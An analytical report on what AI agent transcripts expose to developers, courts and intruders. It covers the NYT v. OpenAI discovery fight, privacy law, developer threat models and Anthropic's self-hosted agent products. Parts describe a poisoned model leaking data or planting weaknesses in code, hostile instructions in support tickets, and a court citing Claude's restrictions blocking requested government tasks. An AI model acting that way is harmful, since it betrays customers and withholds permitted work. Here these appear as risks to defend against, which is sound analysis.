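Judge Stein upheld the production orders on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) sets out his reasoning. Conversations unrelated to the publishers could still be relevant, because OpenAI's fair use defence depended on how people generally used ChatGPT. The court didn't have to choose the least intrusive method. It was enough that the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, that OpenAI had removed identifying details, and that a protective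 order limited what the publishers could do with the logs. Stein also noted that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people recorded in a secret wiretap.

OpenAI complied. Its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes access controls meant to stop the publishers from copying or printing irrelevant material. The company also complains that Wang and the *Times* had relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million user conversations, relevant or not, in another case.

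In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to block the reproduction of protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). On 9 July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026) accuses the company of claiming for two years that it couldn't readily search its logs, although it had already done so, and of continuing to delete logs after the preservation order. The publishers also say that OpenAI had a dataset of 78 million de-identified conversations, which they had requested in June 2025 without knowing what it contained. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs.

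These are allegations. O'Brien and Noveck, in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, quote a company spokesperson who called them "blatantly false" and accused the *Times* of trying to invade the privacy of people with no part in the case. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the court in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history". The court appears not to have ruled on the motion yet.

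OpenAI now uses the disputed sample in its own defence. In a filing of 23 October 2026, it said that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000 (summarised in PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). The parties were still waiting for a decision on summary judgment in early November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

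The case has shown no public leak of a user's conversation, and removing names lowers the risk for the people in the sample. But agent transcripts would be harder to anonymize than a chat about a recipe, which has little to identify anyone once the name is gone. The billing agent's transcript contains source code, internal file names and rows of payments, which together could identify the company and its subscribers.

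### What the law does and doesn't restrain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives different duties to a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. In the billing task, the subscription company is the controller and the developer is normally its processor. For a consumer chat product, the developer is usually a controller. Where a customer buys the model can also change who the processor is. Anthropic is the processor for its own API and for Claude in Microsoft Foundry, but Amazon is the processor when a customer buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

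A processor may use the data only as the controller instructs. It must protect the data, tell the controller about breaches, and delete or return the data when the service ends. If it secretly trained a model on the subscribers' records, it would become a controller for that use and would need its own legal basis. Breaking these rules can bring large fines. But the GDPR doesn't require the data to be unreadable to the processor, and the subscription company is still responsible to its subscribers for choosing that processor.

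The regulation also offers limited protection against foreign court orders. Under Article 48, a judgment from outside the EU that requires a company to transfer or disclose personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, though other grounds for a transfer may still apply. The New York order still covered European users' chats for months. OpenAI said it had to comply while it appealed, and European users got relief through the agreement with the publishers.

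HIPAA applies to hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations, and to the vendors that handle patient data for them. It doesn't generally protect someone who types their own symptoms into a consumer chatbot. A business associate agreement limits what the vendor may do with patient data and requires it to report breaches, but it allows the vendor to store the data and to disclose it under a court order. Anthropic describes its HIPAA terms as an alternative to zero data retention (ZDR), with encryption, access controls and audit logs in place of immediate deletion.

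The coverage has some odd gaps. Anthropic warns customers not to put patient details in the templates that define the format of a model's answers, because it stores those templates separately without the same protection. The agreement covers Claude Code used with an API key only if the customer also has ZDR. Neither the agreement nor ZDR covers Managed Agents, so a hospital couldn't use that hosted service to repair its billing system if the work involved patient records.

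In the United States, disclosure rules depend on who is asking. In a civil lawsuit, each side must produce relevant material in its "possession, custody, or control" if the burden is proportionate. This rule covered the ChatGPT logs. For government requests, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally requires a warrant before a provider hands over the contents of stored messages, and it restricts voluntary disclosure. Congress wrote the Act with e-mail and rented computing in mind, and it is less clear how well it fits prompts sent to a model. Courts can also forbid a provider from telling its customer about a request.

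Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider subject to US jurisdiction can be required to produce data it controls even if the servers are in another country. OpenAI lets eligible customers choose a region, such as Europe, where their data is stored, and some regions also offer inference. That can help a customer satisfy European rules, but OpenAI still controls the data and can still be required to produce it.

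### Is a contract enough?

There is a good case for relying on the contract. Companies already give their e-mail, payroll and source code to cloud providers on this basis, and a developer caught breaking its promises would risk lawsuits, fines and the loss of its business customers. OpenAI's behaviour in the *Times* case is also consistent with taking its promises seriously. Willison pointed out that a company secretly training on everything it received would have had little reason to fight an order to keep more. Most importantly, the preservation order didn't cover ZDR or Enterprise customers, who had the strongest contracts, and none of the 20 million conversations came from business users.

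But the contract that worked best ensured that there was nothing to hand over. Ordinary API customers had terms too, but the order overrode them the day Wang signed it, because the judge wasn't a party to those agreements and had no duty to follow them. Data Privacy and Security Insider advises companies to negotiate what a vendor stores, for how long, and how it would respond to a demand in court, because a customer whose contract omits these points has little leverage once the logs are in dispute.

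Customers also can't easily check whether a developer is keeping its word. They can read an audit report, but they can't see whether a particular prompt is still on a disk. If subscribers' payment records are exposed, the contract may entitle the subscription company to damages, but damages won't make the records private again.

Developers' new products suggest that many customers want more than a contractual promise. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that checks for misuse across many interactions while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. Another version would keep the content on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also puts the stored data in the customer's cloud. Both companies' approaches limit the developer's access technically as well as by contract.

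Neither currently covers a fully hosted agent. Anthropic's Managed Agents service doesn't run sessions under the new safeguards, and OpenAI's agents endpoint is not eligible for ZDR. A contract therefore protects single model calls under ZDR reasonably well, because the developer keeps little that could be stolen or subpoenaed. It protects hosted agents much less, since the developer holds a growing transcript of the session. A company that uses a hosted agent anyway can reduce its exposure by deleting each session when the task ends, along with any files it uploaded separately. It could also remove the old customer file from the repository before the agent starts.

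## Should a threat model count the developer as a party to guard against?

A threat model sets out what someone wants to protect, from whom, and what those parties can do. In the billing task, the subscription company wants to protect its subscribers' records, its code and its passwords. It will certainly count a stranger who hides instructions in a support ticket as a party to guard against. It may be less sure about the developer, which receives every row the agent prints but is also a supplier the company chose and pays. The company can count the developer without accusing it of dishonesty, because it is asking what would happen to the records if the developer's promises failed, and which safeguards would still hold.

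### Five assumptions about the developer

A customer who fully trusts the developer assumes that it keeps its promises and that its systems work. The customer then has to guard only against outsiders and the agent's own mistakes, so an ordinary hosted sandbox is enough.

An honest-but-curious developer runs the service as described but tries to learn what it can from the data passing through. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), a paper on protected inference, applies this cryptography term to a provider that holds the model. The provider answers every prompt faithfully but may also use its computing power to infer sensitive details about the client.

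A court or government agency can order a developer to hand over the user data it has, even if the developer would prefer to keep it private. OpenAI was in this position when the *New York Times* sued it.

A breached developer has an intruder in its systems or a dishonest employee with access to them. The developer may not be at fault and may not know about the breach.

A malicious developer might deliberately keep logs it promised to delete, add hidden code to the software that handles prompts, or train the model to act against its users.

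Even a scrupulously honest company can receive a court order, so these assumptions don't form a single scale from good to bad. The table shows what each safeguard would do for the subscribers' records if it worked as designed.

| Developer | Contract with ZDR | Customer runs the sandbox; developer runs the model | Model runs in a TEE that the customer can check | Customer runs an open-weight model |
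|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trusted | Enough | Adds no privacy that the customer needs | Adds no privacy that the customer needs | Adds no privacy that the customer needs |
| Honest but curious | Limits storage, but the developer can read prompts while answering them | Hides files the agent never prints | Hides prompts | Hides prompts |
| Compelled by law | Leaves little to hand over, unless an order requires new logging | Leaves less to hand over | Leaves no readable text, unless an order makes the developer change the software | Leaves the developer nothing; the customer can still receive an order |
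| Breached | Leaves little to steal later, but an intruder can read live prompts | Keeps the full repository off the developer's disks | Hides prompts, unless an insider can change the software unnoticed | Leaves the developer nothing to steal |
| Malicious | Gives the customer a claim for damages, if it ever finds out | Does little, because the developer can have the agent open any file in the sandbox | Hides prompts, but doesn't make the model behave | Keeps data in if the customer blocks outbound traffic; the model may still misbehave |

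Moving only the sandbox is the arrangement most vulnerable to a malicious developer, because the developer's servers still write the tool calls. A developer that wanted the old customer file could have the agent print it, and the harness would send back the contents as it does any other result. An intruder who controlled those servers could do the same. Moving the sandbox therefore protects much less against a developer that seeks out more data than against one that only looks at what it receives.

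### How published threat models treat the developer

Most of the detailed threat models come from work on confidential computing, which mainly guards against whoever operates the machines. Three other sources are useful to compare with the white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, Cohere's security page, and the Imperial College London survey by Forough and colleagues. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* is guidance for companies that want to run a protected model on their own or rented hardware. *Mind the Trust Gap*, by Biderman, Narayan and Ré, describes the Stanford Hazy Research group's prototype for private chat. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) covers a service that summarises people's messages.

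| Threat model | Does it guard against the machines' operator? | Does it guard against the model developer? | Whom or what must the customer still trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | Yes | Yes, if the customer can audit the software in the TEE | The hardware; without an audit, the developer too |
| NVIDIA | Yes, except that the operator can switch the service off | In part: the developer gets no access to the customer's systems, stored data or logs | The software package that the developer supplies |
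| Cohere | Yes, with the same exception | Yes, and against Cohere's own staff | The chip makers, Intel's attestation service and software that outsiders can inspect |
| Biderman and colleagues | Yes | Not listed | NVIDIA and AMD; in the demonstration, also Microsoft's Azure cloud |
| Forough and colleagues | Yes, as the main adversary | Not listed | The hardware and the software that attestation identifies |
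| Meta | Yes, starting with Meta's own insiders | Meta is both operator and developer | The hardware and software that outsiders can inspect |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three parties: the model owner, the data owner and the service provider that supplies the machines. Each regards the other two as potential attackers. The white paper recommends, as an option, letting the data owner check which program is handling its data and trace where the data goes. Without these checks, the system may still keep the data confidential, but the data owner "must explicitly trust the model owner, not just the service ...".

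The white paper also warns that if the developer alone builds the program that runs inside the TEE, nobody else can be sure that the developer hasn't added a function to reveal the prompts. This warning has some credibility because Anthropic, one of the two companies behind the paper, owns models itself and would benefit if customers assumed that any TEE was enough.

NVIDIA's scheme leaves a similar gap. The model provider supplies the guest image, the software that starts up inside the protected virtual machine and reads the prompts. NVIDIA warns that confidential computing doesn't protect the customer against a malicious guest image, or against an application that logs what it receives. It suggests that the parties can usually agree on signed software, permitted network connections and logging rules instead of giving each other unrestricted access to their source code. But it accepts that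 a customer with especially sensitive data may want a source review or an outside audit.

Biderman and colleagues had less reason to include the developer in their threat model. They worked with models such as Qwen and Gemma, whose weights anyone can download, so the companies that trained those models never handled a prompt. Their threat model would be incomplete for a closed model whose developer also supplied the software around it. Their demonstration was meant to work without trusting the cloud provider, but it ran on Azure virtual machines with closed-source code, so users still had to trust Microsoft.

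The four adversaries in the survey by Forough and colleagues are an outside attacker, another customer on the same machine, a malicious infrastructure operator and a compromised agent. A developer with its own data centre would count as an infrastructure operator, but a developer that rents machines from a cloud company and writes the software inside the TEE wouldn't fit any of the four. The survey assumes that the software inside the TEE is what the customer intends to trust. When a developer wrote that software, this means assuming the developer is honest.

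Before relying on a TEE, the subscription company would need to ask who wrote the program that decrypts its prompts and who else has checked it.

### Why guard against a supplier you trust?

Some developers already count themselves as a risk. Cohere lists itself among the untrusted parties in its design, and says the design should withstand attacks by a privileged insider at the company. Meta names three groups of attackers, the first of which is "malicious or compromised insiders with access to our infrastructure". Even an honest company has reason to guard against insiders, because it can't vouch for every one of its thousands of employees, and an intruder who steals an employee's login has the same access as the employee.

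An audit showed that Meta was right to include its own staff in the threat model. The security firm Trail of Bits examined the WhatsApp system and found 28 problems, eight of them high-severity (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). One of the flaws, since fixed, would have let a malicious insider at Meta load harmful code into the protected environment. If Meta had assumed its staff could be trusted, nobody would have had much reason to look for that flaw.

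Developers are also an unusually attractive target because they serve so many customers. A thief who breaks into the subscription company gets one set of subscribers, while one who breaks into the developer may get records from every business that uses its agents. Litigants may find the developer's logs useful for the same reason. But a large developer can afford a far better security team than most of its customers, so for a small company with poorly maintained laptops, the developer's servers may still be the safer place for the files.

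The main argument against counting the developer as a threat is that it has too much to lose by breaking its contracts. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* assumes for this reason that a provider is honest. The argument is a sensible reason to doubt that a major developer would cheat its business customers as a matter of policy, since one subscription company's records are worth very little to it compared with what it would lose if caught.

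How well reputation deters a provider from misusing data depends on whether customers can detect the misuse. They may notice if a provider tampers with its answers, but they see nothing when an employee reads a prompt, because the answer is unchanged. Reputation also influences the company more than the people who might take the data, since a dishonest employee can sell records without caring about next year's revenue.

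Most businesses with confidential records should therefore plan for the possibility that the developer suffers a breach or receives a court order. Both have already happened to AI developers, and can happen to honest ones. Planning for a malicious developer makes sense for fewer customers, such as a defence ministry, a company that competes directly with the developer, or an organisation whose government is on bad terms with the developer's. A team whose agent edits only public code can treat the developer as fully trusted on privacy.

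Guarding against the developer may also make the system slower, remove some features or expose the company's own network to the agent. If the company spends its whole security budget on hiding prompts from the developer and leaves the agent with a password that gives it broad access, it has probably made itself less safe.

### The developer also made the model

Another objection is that hiding data from the developer doesn't address the company's larger dependence on the developer's model. The developer trained the model, and the model decides which files to open and what to write, so a company that distrusts the developer would have little reason to give the model its records.

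Forough and colleagues support part of this objection. Attestation can show that a particular model is running on genuine hardware, but not that the model's goals match the user's. A model whose weights were poisoned during training would pass attestation and still produce manipulated answers inside a perfectly secure TEE.

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, centered on the same issue. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, the company refused a contract that allowed all lawful uses. The department then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered the removal of its products. In a court filing that March, the department argued that Anthropic might disable its technology or "preemptively alter the behavior of its model" around military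 operations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*.

Anthropic answered that it could not see or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that the Pentagon could test models beforehand, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports. So the Pentagon was already running a closed model where the developer couldn't see the data, as privacy-minded companies hope to do, and it still regarded the developer as a threat.

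On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled two to one for the department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design so that it wouldn't perform certain national-security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The court reasoned that the lack of a kill switch didn't settle the matter, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the department can't keep using old versions forever (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*). The court also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users asked for (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

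The ruling is good evidence that a developer can influence a customer's work without access to the customer's data, but poor evidence that developers sabotage their customers. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" and held that motive didn't matter under the 2018 law. Anthropic had also stated its restrictions openly, in a contract. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law covers only deliberate subversion through deception.

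CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, criticises the majority in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for turning a defence against foreign espionage into a possible way to pressure suppliers. It also points out that a federal judge in California reached the opposite result in August on a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for the appeal to be reheard, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

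For the subscription company, though, the objection is weaker than it seems. Reading a stored prompt is easy, can target a single customer and leaves no trace that the customer can see. Training a model to betray its users is much harder to hide, because the same weights normally serve many customers, any of whom might notice, and the customer can keep its own record of what the agent did. A developer that runs the model could still secretly give one customer a different version or extra instructions. Attestation can expose such a substitution, but only if the customer knows which version to expect.

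A customer can also limit what an untrustworthy model can do. *Tyche* (2025), a design for isolating software in the cloud, assumes that the user, the model owner and the cloud company do not trust one another at all. It places the user's software and the model's software in separate protected areas. The model's software can communicate only with the user's, so it cannot send prompts to anyone else, even if the model owner has built in a function to leak them.

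An agent needs more freedom than this. The billing agent, for example, has to upload its repair. A rigged model could hide subscribers' details in the new code or leave a weakness for someone to exploit later. The company can use the same defences it already needs against prompt injection: a short allowlist, narrow permissions and human review of the change. These work the same way whether the bad instruction came from a stranger's support ticket or from the model's training, although a reviewer could miss a subtle weakness in the code in either case.

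Running the model locally doesn't remove its maker from the threat model either. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), a study of software for running models on a personal computer, includes among its adversaries a "Malicious Model Provider" who supplies a deliberately malformed model file to try to compromise the program that loads it. Anyone who offers the file for download could be this provider, so a customer that uses open weights has to check where its copy came from as well as who trained the model.

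### What the developer fears from the customer

The developer has its own threat model, which includes the customer as a potential adversary. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the model owner to be able to keep its weights secret without trusting the data owner or the service provider, even when the model runs on the customer's premises. They suggest that the weights of models with dangerous capabilities might also have to be hidden from the model owner's own people. NVIDIA likewise doesn't trust the customer with unencrypted weights or the keys to decrypt them.

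*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* assumes that the client is as curious as the provider. The client follows the rules but tries to learn about the weights from any message it receives. *SpliTEE* (2026), another design for private inference, describes two competing goals, hiding the weights from the user and the prompt from the provider. Keeping the model on the provider's server readily hides the weights, which is one reason developers like hosting.

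Hosting a model doesn't keep its parameters completely secret, because a customer can send it many carefully chosen prompts and deduce the parameters from the answers. *SpliTEE* leaves this attack out of its scope. A TEE can't prevent it, because the answers have to leave the TEE for the service to be useful.

A customer that has the protected machine in its own building can also attack it physically, and NVIDIA lists physical attack among the threats that its technology doesn't stop. The subscription company would be unlikely to take a processor apart to steal a model, but a developer that offers this arrangement to everyone has to plan for customers who would.

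The other worry is misuse, which Anthropic gave as the reason for its 30-day storage requirement. Encryption that hides the billing company's records from a dishonest employee would also hide an attacker's instructions from the developer's safety team. Each side's precautions against the other therefore reduce the other's security, even if both are honest.

### A worked example

The value of moving the agent's sandbox depends on the threat model. Suppose the subscription company estimates its average yearly losses from two causes (all figures in this example are invented). The first is damage by the agent, including deleted files, broken systems and the cost of repairs. The second is data exposure, including the consequences of a leak, theft or forced disclosure of subscribers' records.

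| Average loss per year (invented) | Hosted sandbox | Customer-run sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Damage by the agent | $100,000 | $100,000 × *r* |
| Data exposure | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $200,000 | $50,000 + $100,000 × *r* |

The company expects exposure to fall only by half because the rows the agent prints still go to the developer. Here *r* is the damage the agent would do on the company's machines divided by the damage it would do in the hosted sandbox. The two totals are equal when *r* is 1.5, and the move saves money only below that. The company saves $30,000 a year if agent damage rises by a fifth and loses $50,000 a year if it doubles.

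More generally, the break-even value of *r* is 1 plus the reduction in exposure divided by the hosted agent damage. Any extra running cost is subtracted from the reduction before dividing. If the company had to spend $30,000 a year maintaining its own sandbox, the break-even value would drop from 1.5 to 1.2.

The exposure figures depend on the assumption about the developer. If the company trusts the developer fully, moving the sandbox doesn't reduce exposure. The limit is then 1.0, and the move pays only if the agent does less damage on the company's own machines, which is unlikely. A hospital with more sensitive records might put exposure at $400,000 in the hosted sandbox and $200,000 in its own. If agent damage starts at the same level, the hospital could tolerate a threefold increase in it.

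These figures are averages, and very different risks can have the same average. An expected loss of $100,000 a year could come from frequent small accidents or from a 1% chance of losing $10 million. A company that couldn't survive the $10 million loss should give it more weight than the average does. The hardest number to estimate is *r*, because it depends on how well the company can build and maintain a sandbox compared with a provider that does so full time.

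If the developer is malicious, moving only the sandbox to the customer's side could leave a company worse off than hosting would. The developer could direct the agent to print whatever it wanted from the sandbox, so exposure might stay close to $100,000. It would also be sending commands to a machine inside the company's network, which could increase agent damage. To guard against such a developer, the company would have to move the model as well, or run it in a TEE whose software the developer can't secretly change. In either case, it would still have to restrict what the agent can do.

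## What still reaches the developer when the agent moves to the customer's machines?

The worked example assumed that the subscription company could halve its data exposure by running the agent's sandbox itself. The actual reduction depends on which other parts of the agent move with the sandbox and how much the model must read to do the job. In 2026 Anthropic released three products that let customers run more of an agent on their own machines. In all three, the model stays with an outside provider, so whatever the agent reads still leaves the company.

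### Moving only the sandbox

Since May 2026, customers of Anthropic's Managed Agents have been able to supply their own sandbox. The customer runs a program called a worker on a machine it controls. When an engineer starts a session, Anthropic puts it in a queue. The worker checks the queue, claims the session and downloads what the agent needs, such as notes from earlier sessions. The model runs on Anthropic's side and proposes tool calls. The worker carries out each call locally and sends the result back to Anthropic.

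The worker opens every connection from inside the company's network, so the company doesn't have to accept incoming connections from Anthropic. That removes one route for attackers but doesn't limit what the worker sends out. In the billing task, the customer rows that a command prints still go to Anthropic, which adds them to the stored transcript.

In *New in Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic told customers that "files and repositories don't leave" and listed data among the things that stay inside their perimeter. This is true of any file the agent never opens, but false for anything the agent reads. It is also true of the repository as a whole, because these sessions don't accept repositories as attachments and the customer has to copy the code into the sandbox itself. The announcement does mention that the agent loop stays with Anthropic, but readers would need to know that the loop passes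 every result to the model to realize that whatever the agent reads leaves their perimeter. Anthropic's set-up instructions are clearer: "Tool inputs and outputs still flow to Managed Agents on Anthropic's side".

Data can also leave through the agent's memory. Anthropic hosts the memory stores where an agent keeps notes for later sessions, along with their version history, and the worker sends changes back as the agent makes them. If the billing agent records which subscriber it used as a test case, Anthropic receives that note and stores it separately from the transcript, so deleting the transcript wouldn't necessarily delete the note.

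The May release also included tunnels to tools inside a private network, such as the company's ticket system. The tunnels encrypt the traffic, and the company doesn't have to give the ticket system a public address. But the harness at Anthropic is at one end of the tunnel and has to read the ticket to pass it to the model.

A "self-hosted" sandbox can also run on a third party's machines, since Anthropic supports sandboxes rented from firms such as Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal and Vercel. A company that rents one keeps the full repository away from Anthropic but gives it to another infrastructure provider, which it must then add to its threat model.

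### Running Claude Code sessions on company servers

In August 2026 Anthropic introduced a similar option for cloud sessions of Claude Code. An engineer starts a session from a browser or phone, and Anthropic places it in a queue. A program inside the customer's network, called a runner, claims the session, clones the repository and starts Claude Code on its own machine. The harness therefore runs on the customer's side too, while Anthropic keeps the queue and the interface.

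According to Anthropic's *Self-hosted environments*, Claude Code streams the conversation to Anthropic even when the harness runs on the customer's machines, and Anthropic stores the transcript so that the engineer can resume the session on another device.

A customer can have the runner send its model requests to Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud instead of Anthropic. The stream to Anthropic continues, however, so Anthropic still receives the subscribers' records, and the cloud provider now receives them too. The policies the customer has set for its staff through Anthropic's website also no longer apply to those sessions.

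Anthropic's announcement *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* has a section headed "Data stays on your infrastructure". Its first paragraph covers repository copies, build files, secrets and any files the session changes, all of which do stay. The next paragraph explains that prompts, responses and tool results, including code that Claude reads, go to Anthropic. The two paragraphs together are accurate, but the heading alone would mislead a manager who only skims the headings.

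Organisations with ZDR or Anthropic's health-data configuration can't use this product. A company that has ZDR would therefore keep more data from Anthropic by running Claude Code on an engineer's laptop than by giving up ZDR to use its own servers.

### Running the whole service

On 12 November 2026 Anthropic opened a private beta in which customers run all of Managed Agents except the model. The customer operates a server that contains the harness, a PostgreSQL database for the session history, and the workers. The server sends the conversation to the model and receives a tool call. A worker carries out the call, and the server saves the result and includes it in the next request to the model. The customer's server does the coordinating that Anthropic did in the other two products.

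Customers can also keep the agent's credentials in their own password vault, and a proxy still keeps them out of the sandbox. Pogorelec (2026), in *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment*, notes that this protection covers only tools connected through a standard called MCP and "supported API calls", so a company should check how the agent logs in to anything else.

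Anthropic titled its announcement *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026), but the text says that model requests go outside the perimeter, to a destination the customer chooses. Each request carries the conversation history, tool inputs and results, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Anthropic ouvre l'auto-hébergement de Claude Managed Agents* (2026). In *Self-hosted Managed Agents*, a close reading of the product's documentation, Vonk (2026) calls this the agent's entire working memory and warns that public bodies could misread the phrase "inside the perimeter" unless their privacy assessments spell out the difference.

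The customer can now choose who receives that working memory. It can use Anthropic's API, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Agent Platform, Microsoft Foundry or its own gateway in front of one of them. By Vonk's account, the server connects only to destinations the customer has configured, and Anthropic is one of them only if the customer uses Anthropic's API. If the subscription company chooses Bedrock, the rows go to Amazon, and the company's server sends nothing directly to Anthropic. But choosing another platform doesn't always keep the data from Anthropic, because Claude requests made through Foundry still go to Anthropic's infrastructure.

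| | Self-hosted sandboxes | Self-hosted Claude Code environments | Self-hosted Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the work | Anthropic | Anthropic | Customer |
| Sandbox | Customer, or a firm it hires | Customer | Customer |
| Harness | Anthropic | Customer | Customer |
| Credentials | Anthropic's vault for connected tools; customer for anything in the sandbox | Customer by default | Customer |
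| Session history | Anthropic | Anthropic | Customer |
| Model | Anthropic | Anthropic, Amazon or Google | Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft |
| Does Anthropic receive tool results? | Yes | Yes, whoever runs the model | Yes through its own API or Foundry; not directly through Bedrock |
| ZDR | No | No | Yes for model requests, if the customer has it with Anthropic |

The table shows who stores and receives data when everything works as described, but not who can direct the agent. Even in the November product, a malicious or breached model provider could have the agent print any file in the sandbox.

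### What else the server sends, and on what terms

When the November service uses Anthropic's API, every model request also carries identifiers for the session, the agent and the environment, which the customer can't turn off. Vonk reports that these three identifiers contain no names or content but do encode when the customer's server created them, and that Anthropic can use them to attribute usage. This is nearly harmless for the billing task, but a company that wanted to hide how many agents it runs, or at what hours, might object. Other providers don't receive the identifiers.

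A second default lets another Claude model, which may be less capable, answer a request that one of Anthropic's safety classifiers refuses. Anthropic chooses the substitute, and the service doesn't alert the customer, who can find out only by reading the session afterwards. An engineer could approve a repair to the billing code without realising that a weaker model had written part of it. Customers can turn off this fallback with the `inference.model_fallback` setting. KIberblick's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026) describes the same default and adds that Anthropic has no remote access to the customer's server or logs. Both articles rely on Anthropic's documentation. Vonk hadn't run the beta, so he couldn't measure what the server sends in practice.

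A third condition is less clear. *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you* (Owen, 2026) repeats a headline from the technology news site The New Stack, which says Anthropic gives customers "8 hours to act if it flags a safety risk in the software". The headline leaves unclear whether the customer must install an update, stop its agents or only reply, and what happens if it misses the deadline. Such a condition would make sense because Anthropic has no remote access to repair a faulty server itself. Owen concludes that self-hosting suits only teams that can respond at any hour. The headline alone doesn't support that conclusion, but a company considering the beta should ask for the exact clause before it signs, especially if nobody there works at weekends.

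With the November service, the customer stores the transcripts, which removes Anthropic's reason for excluding Managed Agents from ZDR. An existing ZDR agreement then applies to the model requests as it would to any other call to Anthropic's API. Hosting the service doesn't by itself give the customer ZDR, and the exceptions for flagged content and certain models presumably still apply. If the customer uses another provider, that provider's terms govern the requests.

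Anthropic's list of exclusions exempts the self-hosted service under zero data retention (ZDR) but not under its health-data agreement, so a hospital shouldn't assume that running the server itself is enough to let the agent handle patient records.

With ZDR in place, Anthropic holds no transcript for a court to demand or a thief to copy. Subscribers' records accumulate in the company's own database instead, and a court can order the company to produce them. The server never deletes sessions because of their age, so someone has to set a deletion policy. The software can also run without a database, but it then loses its session data whenever it restarts. That would suit a company that wants no lasting record, but would leave no session data to investigate after an accident.

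### Security work that passes to the customer

A company that runs the sandbox itself also becomes responsible for containing the agent. The table shows how Anthropic's published division of responsibilities for self-hosted sandboxes applies to the billing agent.

| What the customer must do | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Remove unneeded privileges from the sandbox, run the agent as an ordinary user and make system files read-only | Hostile code gains more control over the machine |
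| Restrict outbound traffic | A hijacked agent can send the customer file to any address |
| Store the worker's key safely and replace it regularly | A thief can claim queued sessions and submit false results |
| Separate work that involves different levels of trust | One key gives access to several users' sessions |
| Give each sandbox only its own session's secret | One session can reach memory meant for another |
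| Limit the tools' permissions and the folders they can reach | A bad command damages more than the billing code |
| Redact or delete the worker's logs | Copies of subscribers' records build up on the company's disks |
| Clear away leftover copies of the agent's memory | Later sessions on the same machine may read them |

Anthropic stops the agent from changing the original of a "read-only" memory store, but a shell command can still alter the copy in the sandbox, and later steps in the session may read the altered copy. Anthropic advises customers who can't accept this to remove the agent's shell access.

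Anthropic can't do these jobs. It doesn't inspect the software in the customer's sandbox, so it wouldn't notice if an attacker had tampered with that software. It may notice unusual use of a stolen key but can't know that the key is stolen. The customer can cancel a key, and the cancellation takes effect on the worker's next call.

By default, a Claude Code runner serves one person at a time and shuts down when that person's sessions finish, so the company's own systems can restart it with a clean disk. The company still has to build the software image, keep enough runners available and control their network access.

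The full November service requires more work from the customer. KIberblick lists securing the server and the database, installing updates and watching for unusual use, all of which Anthropic used to do. The agent's shell has the same permissions as the worker, and only the surrounding container or virtual machine isolates it. A company that serves several clients, or runs agents with different levels of trust, needs a separate installation for each. Customers also lose features such as scheduled jobs and ready-made skills for office documents. Existing agents and sessions don't transfer, although software written for the hosted service can use the same core API.

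How well a company carries out these duties largely determines *r*, the worked example's ratio of the damage an agent does on the company's machines to the damage it does in a hosted sandbox. A company with an experienced platform team might keep *r* close to 1, but one that starts a worker on an office server, with its usual permissions and open internet access, could easily push *r* past the break-even point of 1.5 and lose more from accidents than it gains in privacy. Anthropic "strongly" recommends its hosted version of Claude Code for most enterprises. It has a commercial interest in doing so, but the number of duties on the list gives the advice some support.

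### OpenAI's choices, and a company that went the other way

OpenAI also lets customers separate the harness from the machine where the agent acts. In its Agents API, OpenAI runs the Codex harness, and customers choose between a sandbox that OpenAI hosts and one of their own. This resembles Anthropic's May arrangement and has the same weakness, because OpenAI keeps the session state so that work can continue later. OpenAI says that a self-hosted sandbox doesn't make the service eligible for ZDR. It also offers data residency for the service only in the United States, which could rule the service out for a European company with strict rules on data location.

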